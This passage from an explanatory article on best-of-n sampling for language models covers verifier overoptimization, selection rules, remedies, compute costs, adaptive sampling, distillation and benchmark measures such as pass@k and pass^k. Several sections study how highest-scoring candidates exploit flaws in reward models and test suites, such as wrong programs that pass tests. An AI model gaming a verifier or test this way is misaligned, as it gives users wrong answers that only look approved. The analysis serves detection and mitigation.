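This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the peak's variation, while a linear fit in M explained 57.1%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a linear fit in log M was almost as good for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%. It was slightly better than the square-root fit when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the square-root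 fit was significantly better. If a reward model overoptimizes at 100 candidates, doubling the preference data would raise the best achievable quality only a little.

### Why the highest scores can belong to wrong answers

We can see more exactly where the decline comes from when every answer is either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe best-of-n as a contest between two groups of candidates.

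1. If each candidate is right with probability p, a set of n contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones.
2. The system returns a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one.
3. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m) when m is large.
4. At small n the means decide the contest. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. As n grows, the square root keeps growing, so the group with the larger σ eventually produces the highest score, even if its mean is lower.

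For bell curves this gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Keeps improving |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Improves, then worsens |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Worsens, then improves |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Keeps getting worse |

The second row is overoptimization, and it is the dangerous one, because a test with few candidates would make the verifier look good. Setting the two highest scores equal gives a rough crossover point, where μc and σc describe the right answers and μw and σw the wrong ones:

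n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.3 larger, n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 260. This is only a rough scale, because a small error in estimating the standard deviations can change it greatly. If the difference were 0.2, n* would be about 270,000, and if it were 0.5, about 7.

It is also not the best n. By the time the two highest scores are level, accuracy has already been falling for a while. To see this, suppose half of all candidates are right, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Calculating the accuracy directly from the two curves gives:

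| Candidates | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 256 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 49% |

The best n here is around 16, far below the crossover at 260. With about 4,000 candidates, the system does no better than if it returned the first answer.

Yano and colleagues tested the account on the published collection of 10,000 answers per problem from *Large Language Monkeys*, scoring the answers with six recent reward models. They tabulated the scores for each reward model on three pairings of a generator with a mathematics benchmark, giving 18 combinations. Right answers had higher average scores in all 18, and wrong answers had more widely spread scores in 16. For one Skywork reward model on school mathematics, right answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers averaged 1.1 with a variance of 5.3.

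The table below shows the accuracy of two of the reward models. For each model, the second row covers only the problems on which the researchers found overoptimization.

| Reward model | Problems | 32 candidates | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | All | 32.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Overoptimized | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
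| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Overoptimized | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, even though accuracy on some problems had collapsed. The researchers grouped these problems by their results, so the size of the collapse is a poor guide to what would happen on a new problem. Most sets of 8,192 drawn from a pool of 10,000 also contain the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the last column depends heavily on one answer per problem.

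The bell-curve version predicts that accuracy will eventually fall when right answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers have the wider spread. About 71% of cases in the experiment fit this pattern, yet overall average accuracy never fell. For many problems, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 candidates. Another likely reason is that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, wrong answers usually had a longer tail of very low scores than of very high ones. Very low scores widen the spread, but answers with those scores are never selected. A practitioner should therefore check the top of the score range directly rather than rely on the variance.

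### Wrong programs that pass the tests

By contrast, when a test suite only passes or fails programs, drawing more of them raises accuracy on any single problem towards the ceiling described in the section on scoring and never lowers it, provided that returning nothing counts as a failure. More attempts do harm only when a wrong program is worse than no program, which is often true of software that people will run.

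Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, used the original tests as the verifier, and judged correctness with the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost a fixed number of points, and returning nothing earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models shown from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though making more attempts carried no penalty itself. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero.

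The decline comes from the mix of problems. A system that stops at the first passing program solves the easy problems within a few attempts. Later attempts go to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs is wrong. Suppose half the problems are easy, and on these 90% of programs are right and the tests catch the rest. On the other half, 2% of programs are right and 5% are wrong but pass. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the average score is 0.435 after one attempt, 0.466 after two and 0.458 after three. With a penalty of 4, the average already falls at the second attempt.

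Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weak model can't match a strong one with any number of attempts if the strong model's single attempt is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The wrong programs that passed typically mishandled inputs that the original tests didn't cover. One converted decimal numbers to whole numbers, and another failed on an empty list. The wrong programs also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than correct ones did. The researchers used tests written by people, and tests written by a language model could miss more or fewer mistakes.

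A weak model's passing programs can be wrong more often than a strong model's, even when the tests catch a larger share of the weak model's mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the original HumanEval tests let through 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The share of passing programs that are wrong matters more to users, because they receive only programs that pass.

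### Is taking the highest score the right rule?

If a large n can make the answer worse, another way of choosing among the same candidates might be better. Theorists have disagreed about this since 2025, mostly over what to measure.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the average true reward of the returned answer. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the answers the generator normally writes, is a small number ε². They prove that the loss from best-of-n, compared with an ideal way of answering, can still grow in proportion to √(n·ε²). A rare answer can cause this. An answer with probability 3/n appears among n candidates more than 95% of the time, but it contributes so little to the average that the reward model can be wrong about it by as much as ε·√(n/3). If ε is 0.1, the error can reach 0.2 with 12 candidates and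 2 with 1,200.

The loss also depends on what these theorists call coverage, which is how much more often the ideal system would give its answers than the generator does. (The word has a different meaning in pass@k.) If the ideal answer is a thousand times rarer in the generator's output, a small n will miss it, while a large n risks overoptimization. Huang and colleagues show that plain best-of-n handles this trade-off less well than the best possible method, and they propose a more complicated rule that does better in theory. But when rewards are only right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already optimal.

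Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that average reward is often the wrong measure. (Adam Block worked on both papers.) Most reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward has no clear meaning, and developers usually report how often one answer beats another. The reply therefore measures the true win rate against a single sample from the generator. It measures the verifier's error as the share of answer pairs that it ranks wrongly, counting ties as half. If that share is ε, the loss is at most of the order of

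n·ε·log(1/ε) + the loss from good answers too rare to find with n candidates

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so the best n balances them. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no other method using the same candidates and scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. That helps explain why a simple rule works well in practice. But the guarantee is weak for a mediocre verifier. If the verifier misranks 20% of pairs, the first term passes 1, the largest possible loss in win rate, at four candidates.

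The two results are compatible. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so rare disasters hardly affect it, whereas average reward also reflects how bad they are. For drafting emails, the win rate is probably the better guide, and the reply's defence of best-of-n is convincing. For medical advice or commands that an agent will execute, the size of the worst mistakes matters, and the warning from 2025 applies. Both papers agree that plain best-of-n gets worse when n is too large.

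### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop drawing candidates early. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treat the higher-scoring curve as the right answers, and estimate n* from the two curves. After at least 32 candidates, the system stops if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*. The rule needs no answer key, but it assumes that scores form two bell curves and that right answers score higher on average. Right answers did not score higher in 11% of the cases in the study, although early stopping could do harm in only about 1% of them.

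For the Skywork model in the table above, with 8,192 planned candidates, early stopping raised accuracy on the overoptimized problems from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of the 15.8% reached with 32 candidates. Accuracy over all problems stayed at 37.3% with this model and rose from 34.3% to 35.0% with the other reward model. Early stopping recovers so little accuracy partly because n* is larger than the best n, as in the worked example. Its main benefit is arguably that it saved 28% to 32% of the computation.

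A second approach penalizes answers that the generator rarely writes. Huang and colleagues' rule subtracts a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the change in an answer's relative probability. The rule therefore penalizes making a rare answer 1,000 times as likely far more than making a common one twice as likely. If the sizes of the scores are meaningful and the strength of the penalty is tuned, a larger n no longer does harm. According to Sriraman and Block, though, plain best-of-n with a well-tuned n mostly did better in the experiments, with either higher quality or fewer samples. They also prove that the χ² rule can be much worse than their own when the goal is a high win rate.

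The paper's alternative is to draw N candidates and return one at random from the top-scoring 1/M. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but outscores everything else. With 1,600 candidates, plain best-of-n returns such an answer 80% of the time. Picking at random from the top 100 (M = 16) returns one about 1.6% of the time, the same as best-of-16. The method assumes that the verifier ranks most ordinary pairs of answers correctly, and M still needs tuning. The gain over using a smaller n is modest. By the verifier's own ranking, a random pick from the top 100 of 1,600 beats a single sample 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16, which takes a hundredth of the computation. According to the paper, plain best-of-n is likely to remain the usual choice when nobody needs to raise n freely.

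Some older evidence also suggests that a penalty may help no more than stopping early. When Gao and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning with a penalty on its KL divergence, the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Soft selection picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(b × score), instead of always taking the highest score. With b = 1, candidates scoring 2, 1 and 0 are chosen 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and as b grows the method approaches plain best-of-n. An overrated answer with a small lead therefore does less damage, but one with a huge score is still chosen nearly every time. Soft selection also requires the gaps between scores to be meaningful, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. Aouad and colleagues tested both methods and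 found that peak reward followed the same slow curve as data increased, so soft selection did not remove the limit set by the amount of data.

Combining several verifiers can help if they make different mistakes, because the others may give a lower score to an answer that one of them overrates. Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing one call to a random judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On the mathematics questions of MATH-500, it changed the share by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the judges shared many of their mistakes.

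Iyengar shows that, with very many candidates, extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, the nine votes raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, so the condition held on average. A developer can check this condition on a few hundred labelled answers before using a panel.

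### How to notice the problem

The clearest sign of a problem is that the verifier's score keeps rising while independent ratings of the answers do not. To check, a developer can draw a large set of candidates for each of a few hundred prompts and record which answer the verifier would choose from the first 4, 16, 64 and 256. The developer then has people rate the chosen answers without seeing the scores, or checks the answers with tests kept separate from the verifier. If the results level off as n grows, the extra candidates are wasted. If the results get worse, selection at that n is overoptimizing the verifier's score.

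If the candidates are labelled, the developer can check more directly by sorting each prompt's candidates by score and comparing the accuracy of the highest scorers with that of the ones just below. With a good verifier, the highest scorers are right most often. In the bell-curve example above, 73% of candidates with scores near 2.5 are right, but only 42% of those with scores near 5. A drop like that is a warning even if accuracy has not yet fallen at the current n, because a larger n will more often return an answer from the unreliable top of the range.

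Averages can hide the problem, as they did in the experiments by Yano and colleagues, so it helps to plot accuracy against n separately for easy and hard prompts or for different kinds of task. It also helps to read the chosen answers. If those chosen at large n share a feature that those chosen at small n lack, such as unusual length or a confident tangent like the tornado answer, the verifier may be rewarding that feature. For code, the equivalent sign is a growing share of chosen programs that pass the test suite but fail on new inputs, especially unusual ones such as an empty list.

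A verifier that passed these checks can fail them after the team changes the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model. With 16 of the reward models, a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. Any score threshold therefore needs to be reset whenever the generator changes.

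## Choosing how many candidates to draw

Each extra candidate costs money and usually adds less accuracy than the one before. Overoptimization, covered in the previous section, limits how large n should be, but cost often sets a lower limit.

### What each candidate costs

A best-of-n system uses computation to read the prompt, write the candidates and score them. The computation for writing grows in proportion to n, but the system can read the prompt just once, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token and all n candidates can start from the same stored result. Depending on the verifier, scoring the candidates can take more computation than generating them.

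Suppose the generator costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. (Real prices differ between models and change often.) The prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each answer is 1,000. One possible verifier is a small reward model that costs $0.10 per million tokens and rereads the prompt with each answer. Another is a judge that costs as much per token as the generator, processes the prompt once, and writes 2,000 tokens about each answer.

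| Cost per prompt | n = 1, no scoring | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, prompt processed each time | $0.03 | $0.12 | $0.48 | $1.92 |
| Candidates, prompt processed once | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.18 | $0.66 |
| Prompt processed once, plus reward model | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.20 | $0.73 |
| Prompt processed once, plus judge | $0.03 | $0.17 | $0.55 | $2.09 |

With 16 candidates, sharing the prompt reduces the cost of generation from 16 times that of a single answer to 6 times. Adding the judge raises the total to 18 times.

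Whether this is worth paying depends on the value of a right answer. Suppose each candidate is right with probability 0.3, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the section on scoring. Accuracy is then 30% with one candidate, 65.2% with four, 79.3% with 16 and 79.4% with 64. Going from one candidate to four pays off if a right answer is worth at least $0.39 more than a wrong one. That threshold rises to $2.72 for going from four to 16, and to about $1,600 for going from 16 to 64. A developer can do the same calculation with measured accuracies, and should include cheaper generators, since several draws from a cheap model can cost less than one from an expensive model, as in the DeepSeek results on software bugs.

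As n grows, delay increases much more slowly than the amount of computation if there is enough hardware to generate all the candidates at once. The user then waits for the slowest candidate and its score. If answers take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a bell-curve spread, the slowest of four takes about 25 seconds, the slowest of 16 about 29 and the slowest of 64 about 32. The wait is worse when a few answers take several times longer than usual, because a larger n makes it more likely that at least one candidate will be that slow. A deadline solves this but favours short answers. A knockout tournament adds a delay for every round.

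### When checking is the expensive part

Sometimes the trustworthy check costs far more than the candidate, for instance when a test suite runs for an hour or an expert has to read the answer. A cheap score can then decide which candidates deserve the check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives the average cost of finding one right answer when the system checks only candidates above a score threshold:

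cost per success = (c + v·q) / s

Here c is the cost of producing and cheaply scoring one candidate, v is the cost of a full check, q is the share of candidates above the threshold, and s is the share that are both above the threshold and correct.

Suppose a candidate costs $0.01, a check costs $1, and 5% of candidates are right. Checking every candidate costs $20.20 per right answer found. If the top tenth by score contains 60% of the right answers, checking only that tenth costs $3.67 per right answer. If the top hundredth contains 15% of them, checking only that hundredth costs $2.67. But if the top thousandth contains just 2%, the cost rises to $11, because the system has to generate 1,000 candidates for every one it checks.

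Nobody knows the best threshold for a new prompt in advance, so the paper's method works in stages. It tries different combinations of drawing more candidates and running more checks, and it always checks the highest-scoring unchecked candidate next. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, which is not true of an overoptimized verifier.

Scoring candidates with a verifier does not always beat a majority vote, which needs no verifier. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats verifier calls as the main demand on compute. On MATH, choosing among 64 solutions by verifier score reached 42.4%, while a majority vote reached 44.6%. The paper's own method, which uses the verifier more selectively, reached 55.2% with an average of 44.8 calls, so the verifier was useful, but scoring 64 finished solutions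 was a poor way to use it.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A fixed compute budget can also be used serially, on one longer attempt. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared sequential revisions with independent answers, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained to revise its own answers to MATH problems. Revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent answers. With 128 answers per problem, the model did best on the easiest problems using only revisions, and on harder ones using a mix of revisions and fresh starts. A fresh start can try a different method instead of staying close to the previous answer, as revisions usually do. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system still needed a verifier or a vote to choose from the sequence.

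Generating one long answer looks worse when the limit is time rather than tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long answer used tokens more efficiently than several shorter ones on a set of mathematics problems, but that parallel answers could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast. They chose the final answer by majority vote, so best-of-n would need extra time to score the candidates.

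*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of compute with stronger models and far larger budgets. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The paper also includes existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

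| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Usual limit | Gain from exceeding the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 86 | 10 million | up to 7.3 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 100 | 30 million | up to 16 million | 0.3 points |
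| HealthBench Hard, medical conversations | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million | not compared | not compared |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network attack | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million | not compared | not compared |

Each model made ten attempts at every task in the main experiment. Within an attempt it could submit up to 999 answers, and when the text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier parts. In five of the ten attempts, the model was told whether each submission was right. That feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting raised the solve rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. A reliable verifier can therefore guide a single long attempt as well as choose among finished ones.

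The researchers then asked whether it was better to spend the whole budget on one attempt or give a tenth of it to each of ten attempts. These are the averages for the six models on the five main benchmarks, at the token limits in the previous table:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
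| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Short questions gained much more from parallel attempts than long tasks did. On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools, ten attempts did better than one only near the top of the tested range of total tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to finish the task. With a million tokens for a SWE-Bench Pro task, it is better to use them all in one attempt.

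These are coverage figures, so they are upper limits for best-of-n. For expert questions, no available verifier is likely to come close to the 60.6%. The single-attempt figures are also inflated, because one attempt could submit many answers. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but the comparison between one attempt and ten had the same result.

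The HealthBench result is the least convincing. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful if its best score reached 0.38, the median of all attempts. About half of single attempts therefore succeed by definition. The grading errors are also large, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. When any of ten attempts can count, one score that is too high is enough for success, so the errors don't cancel out as the researchers argue, even if they are as often too low as too high. An answer that deserves 0.2 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time if the errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is probably smaller. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more trustworthy because the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

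The gain from parallel attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, although six models can show only a rough trend. Three of the four newest models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so its average gain of 2.8 points amounts to a third of a task. Even so, these results are a reason to test a single longer attempt before paying for ten short ones when using a newer model for long tasks.

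McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance over a range of budgets instead of at a single one. They also recommend that evaluators state how many submissions the model could make, what feedback it received, and how they divided the budget between long and parallel attempts. Evaluators should compare older and newer models at the same budgets, over a wide range, because newer models often show their advantage only with a large budget. Of 61 published sources the researchers reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not say how many independent attempts the model made at each task.

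### Drawing more only where it helps

Using the same n for every prompt wastes candidates on easy ones. Codex solved the three problems in the section on drawing candidates with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If a reliable test suite checks each program and the system stops at the first that passes, with a limit of 100, it draws an average of 1.1, 5.9 and 79 programs for these problems. In total, that is 71% fewer programs than drawing 100 for each problem, with the same coverage.

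Snell and colleagues made an influential early argument for adjusting the computation to the problem. They sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and picked the best method for each level. This matched or nearly matched best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the generations, such as 16 instead of 64. But they estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 samples and left that computation out of the comparison. Their method also kept the amount of computation per problem fixed and varied only how it was used. On the hardest problems, none of the methods for searching with a verifier made much progress.

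A practical system has to estimate a problem's difficulty while it draws candidates. The simplest rule, which *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes, is to stop once a candidate's score exceeds a target. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* tested this rule on the Countdown puzzle against a vote that stops when one answer has a large enough lead. With about two draws on average, the verifier was more accurate than the vote with any number of draws. A verifier can accept the first candidate because, unlike a vote, it doesn't need several answers to compare.

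Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, set the target from the cost of another draw. They use the solution to a classic puzzle called Pandora's box, in which opening each box costs money and reveals a prize, and the player may keep only the best prize. The target τ is the score at which one more draw would gain, on average, exactly what it costs:

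average of max(score − τ, 0) = cost of one draw

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the compute for each draw is worth 0.02 points. If the best score so far is τ, one more draw raises it by (1 − τ)²/2 on average. This gain equals 0.02 when τ = 0.8, so the system stops at the first candidate that scores above 0.8. It takes five draws on average and returns an average score of 0.9. Best-of-n would need nine draws to reach the same average.

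The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown in advance. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the target from the scores seen so far, setting it deliberately high at first and lowering it as the estimate becomes more certain. They also rescale the scores, because a score that is excellent for one prompt may be ordinary for another. On two collections of conversational prompts, their method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations. That reward comes from a reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would like the answers equally well.

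These stopping rules require drawing candidates one after another, which is slower than sampling in parallel. If an answer takes 20 seconds, five in a row take 100 seconds, while nine at once take about 27 under the earlier assumptions. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) avoids most of this delay by working in two rounds. It first draws a few candidates for each prompt in a batch to see how much the scores vary, then divides the remaining draws among the prompts accordingly.

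Suppose two prompts share 32 draws, and their scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 for the first prompt and 0.2 for the second. With 16 draws each, the best scores average 1.06 above their prompts' means. Giving the first prompt 28 draws and the second four raises that average to 1.11. An even split would need about 39 draws in total to match it. Tests with 12 pairs of language model and reward model showed a similar benefit. The method outperformed an even split of the same budget and was competitive with an even split of a budget 20% larger.

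Problems that seem harder do not always need more draws. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a controller that assigns up to eight samples per prompt. The controller saved more samples on MATH than on GSM8K, although GSM8K's school arithmetic is easier. Extra draws are also wasted on problems the model never solves.

A model can also learn to adjust the length of a single answer. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to start each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. Responses became 41% shorter on average. The model was more accurate when it chose a brief mode, which suggests it had learned to recognize the easier problems.

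### Training a model to give its best-of-n answer at once

If a company always uses the same verifier and the same n, it can train the generator to directly produce the kind of answer that best-of-n would have chosen. This is called distillation. The generator then draws only one answer per prompt, so no computation is spent on discarded candidates.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that, apart from ties, best-of-n behaves like a model trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the logarithm of an answer's percentile in the verifier's ranking. The training includes a penalty on KL divergence that gets weaker as n grows. Because of the logarithm, moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th increases the reward as much as moving from the 10th to the top, so the model learns mainly to avoid bad answers.

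Drawing many candidates for every training prompt would be slow, so the practical version uses three:

1. The model in training writes one answer, and a slightly older copy of it writes two.
2. Training makes the better of the older copy's two answers more likely.
3. If the model's own answer scores below both of the others, training makes it less likely.
4. The older copy moves a little towards the current model, and the process repeats.

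Choosing the best of two answers from a model that already gives best-of-2 answers is equivalent to best-of-4, and ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. The developer therefore doesn't have to fix n in advance, but has to stop adding rounds before the model overoptimizes the verifier. Google used this method for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

Distillation usually captures only part of the benefit. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate best-of-100 on summaries of Reddit posts. It came closer to real best-of-100 than the other training methods did, but best-of-100 itself still had the highest win rates and rewards. For one post in the paper, a separate reward model scored the original model's summary at 3.08, the distilled model's at 6.79 and best-of-100's at 9.18. In an experiment with film reviews,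 simply training the model on the answers best-of-n chose worked poorly.

Training a model to replace best-of-16 with a single answer saves compute overall only if the model is used on enough prompts. If training takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, it breaks even after about 670,000 prompts, ignoring the compute used for scoring. The method of Amini and colleagues also has to estimate, once, how the original model's answers rank for each training prompt. With 32 samples per prompt, this took ten minutes on a single GPU and was enough to give competitive results.

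A distilled model also returns its answer without checking it. Best-of-n with a test suite runs every program before returning one, whereas a distilled model has only learned what passing programs tend to look like. If the verifier changes, the model has to be trained again. Distillation is therefore reasonable for qualities such as tone and clarity, but it is a poor replacement for a reliable test that takes little compute to run.

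Zhang and Zhang (2026) apply the same idea to problems with checkable answers in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. They prove that the average reward of a trained model's single answer is at least the best-of-K reward of the model that wrote the training answers, minus terms that depend on how well training succeeds and how much data there is. In their experiments, updating the model's reference point during training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 46.6%.

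### Training a model for use with best-of-n

The opposite approach keeps the n draws and trains the generator to make better use of them. Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, which tends to make the model repeat its safest answer. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) instead reward the answer the whole system returns.

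With a perfect verifier, the system solves a problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct and n is the number of candidates. A small increase in p raises this probability by about n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With 32 candidates, that factor is about 17 for a problem with p = 0.02 and only 0.0005 for one with p = 0.3. Training the model to maximize this probability therefore puts most of the weight on problems it rarely solves and little on those that 32 attempts would almost certainly solve anyway.

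For Gemma 2B, this training raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%, and coverage with 32 candidates from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, coverage with 16 candidates rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. These gains are useful because ordinary reinforcement learning often reduces coverage. But on MATH the system still returned a wrong answer for more than half of the problems where at least one candidate was correct, so a better verifier could have helped far more.

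A model trained this way may also be a poor choice for anyone who draws fewer candidates. If p is 0.1, 32 candidates already give 96.6% coverage, so training does little to raise p further. A company that later cut its costs by drawing only one answer would get such a problem right only 10% of the time.

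## Reading scores obtained with best-of-n

A benchmark score is usually a single percentage, and very different procedures can produce the same one. A score of 80% may mean that the model solved 80% of the problems on its first attempt, that a verifier picked each answer from 64 candidates and was right on 80% of the problems, or that the model solved 80% of the problems at least once in ten tries.

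### Four measures

Suppose two systems are each right in 50% of single attempts. The erratic system has a 50% chance of being right on each problem, while the consistent system is always right on half the problems and never on the rest. Each makes eight attempts per problem. The verifier, like the one in the section on scoring, accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Measure | What it counts | Erratic system | Consistent system |
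|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | Average share of attempts that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage (pass@8) | Problems with at least one right attempt | 99.6% | 50% |
| Selected accuracy | Problems where the returned attempt is right | 89.7% | 50% |
| All-attempts success (pass^8) | Problems where all eight attempts are right | 0.4% | 50% |

Extra attempts don't help the consistent system. Its eight candidates for a problem are either all right or all wrong, so the verifier's choice makes no difference. With a good verifier, the erratic system is a far better generator for best-of-n. Without one, the consistent system is more useful, because people can learn which problems to give it.

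Selected accuracy always lies between all-attempts success and coverage, because the selected answer must be right when every candidate is right and wrong when none is. It is normally higher than single-attempt accuracy, but it can be lower if the verifier tends to pick wrong answers over right ones.

All-attempts success, written pass^k, matters for work that has to go right every time. If each attempt is right with probability p, all k are right with probability pᵏ. An agent that handles a refund correctly 95% of the time gets 20 refunds in a row right only 36% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) traces the measure to τ-bench, an agent benchmark from 2024, and applies it to 507 tasks in business software, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt succeeds only if it makes every required change to the database and no others.

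Researchers can estimate pass^k by the same kind of counting as coverage. If c of N attempts at a problem were right, they work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains only right ones, then average over the problems:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Raising c/N to the power k instead gives too high a figure on average. If p = 0.5, k = 2 and a researcher makes only two attempts, this shortcut averages 37.5%, while the formula averages the true value of 25%. The matching shortcut for coverage gives too low a figure, so a team that used both would make its agent look more consistent than it is.

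### Where real agents fall

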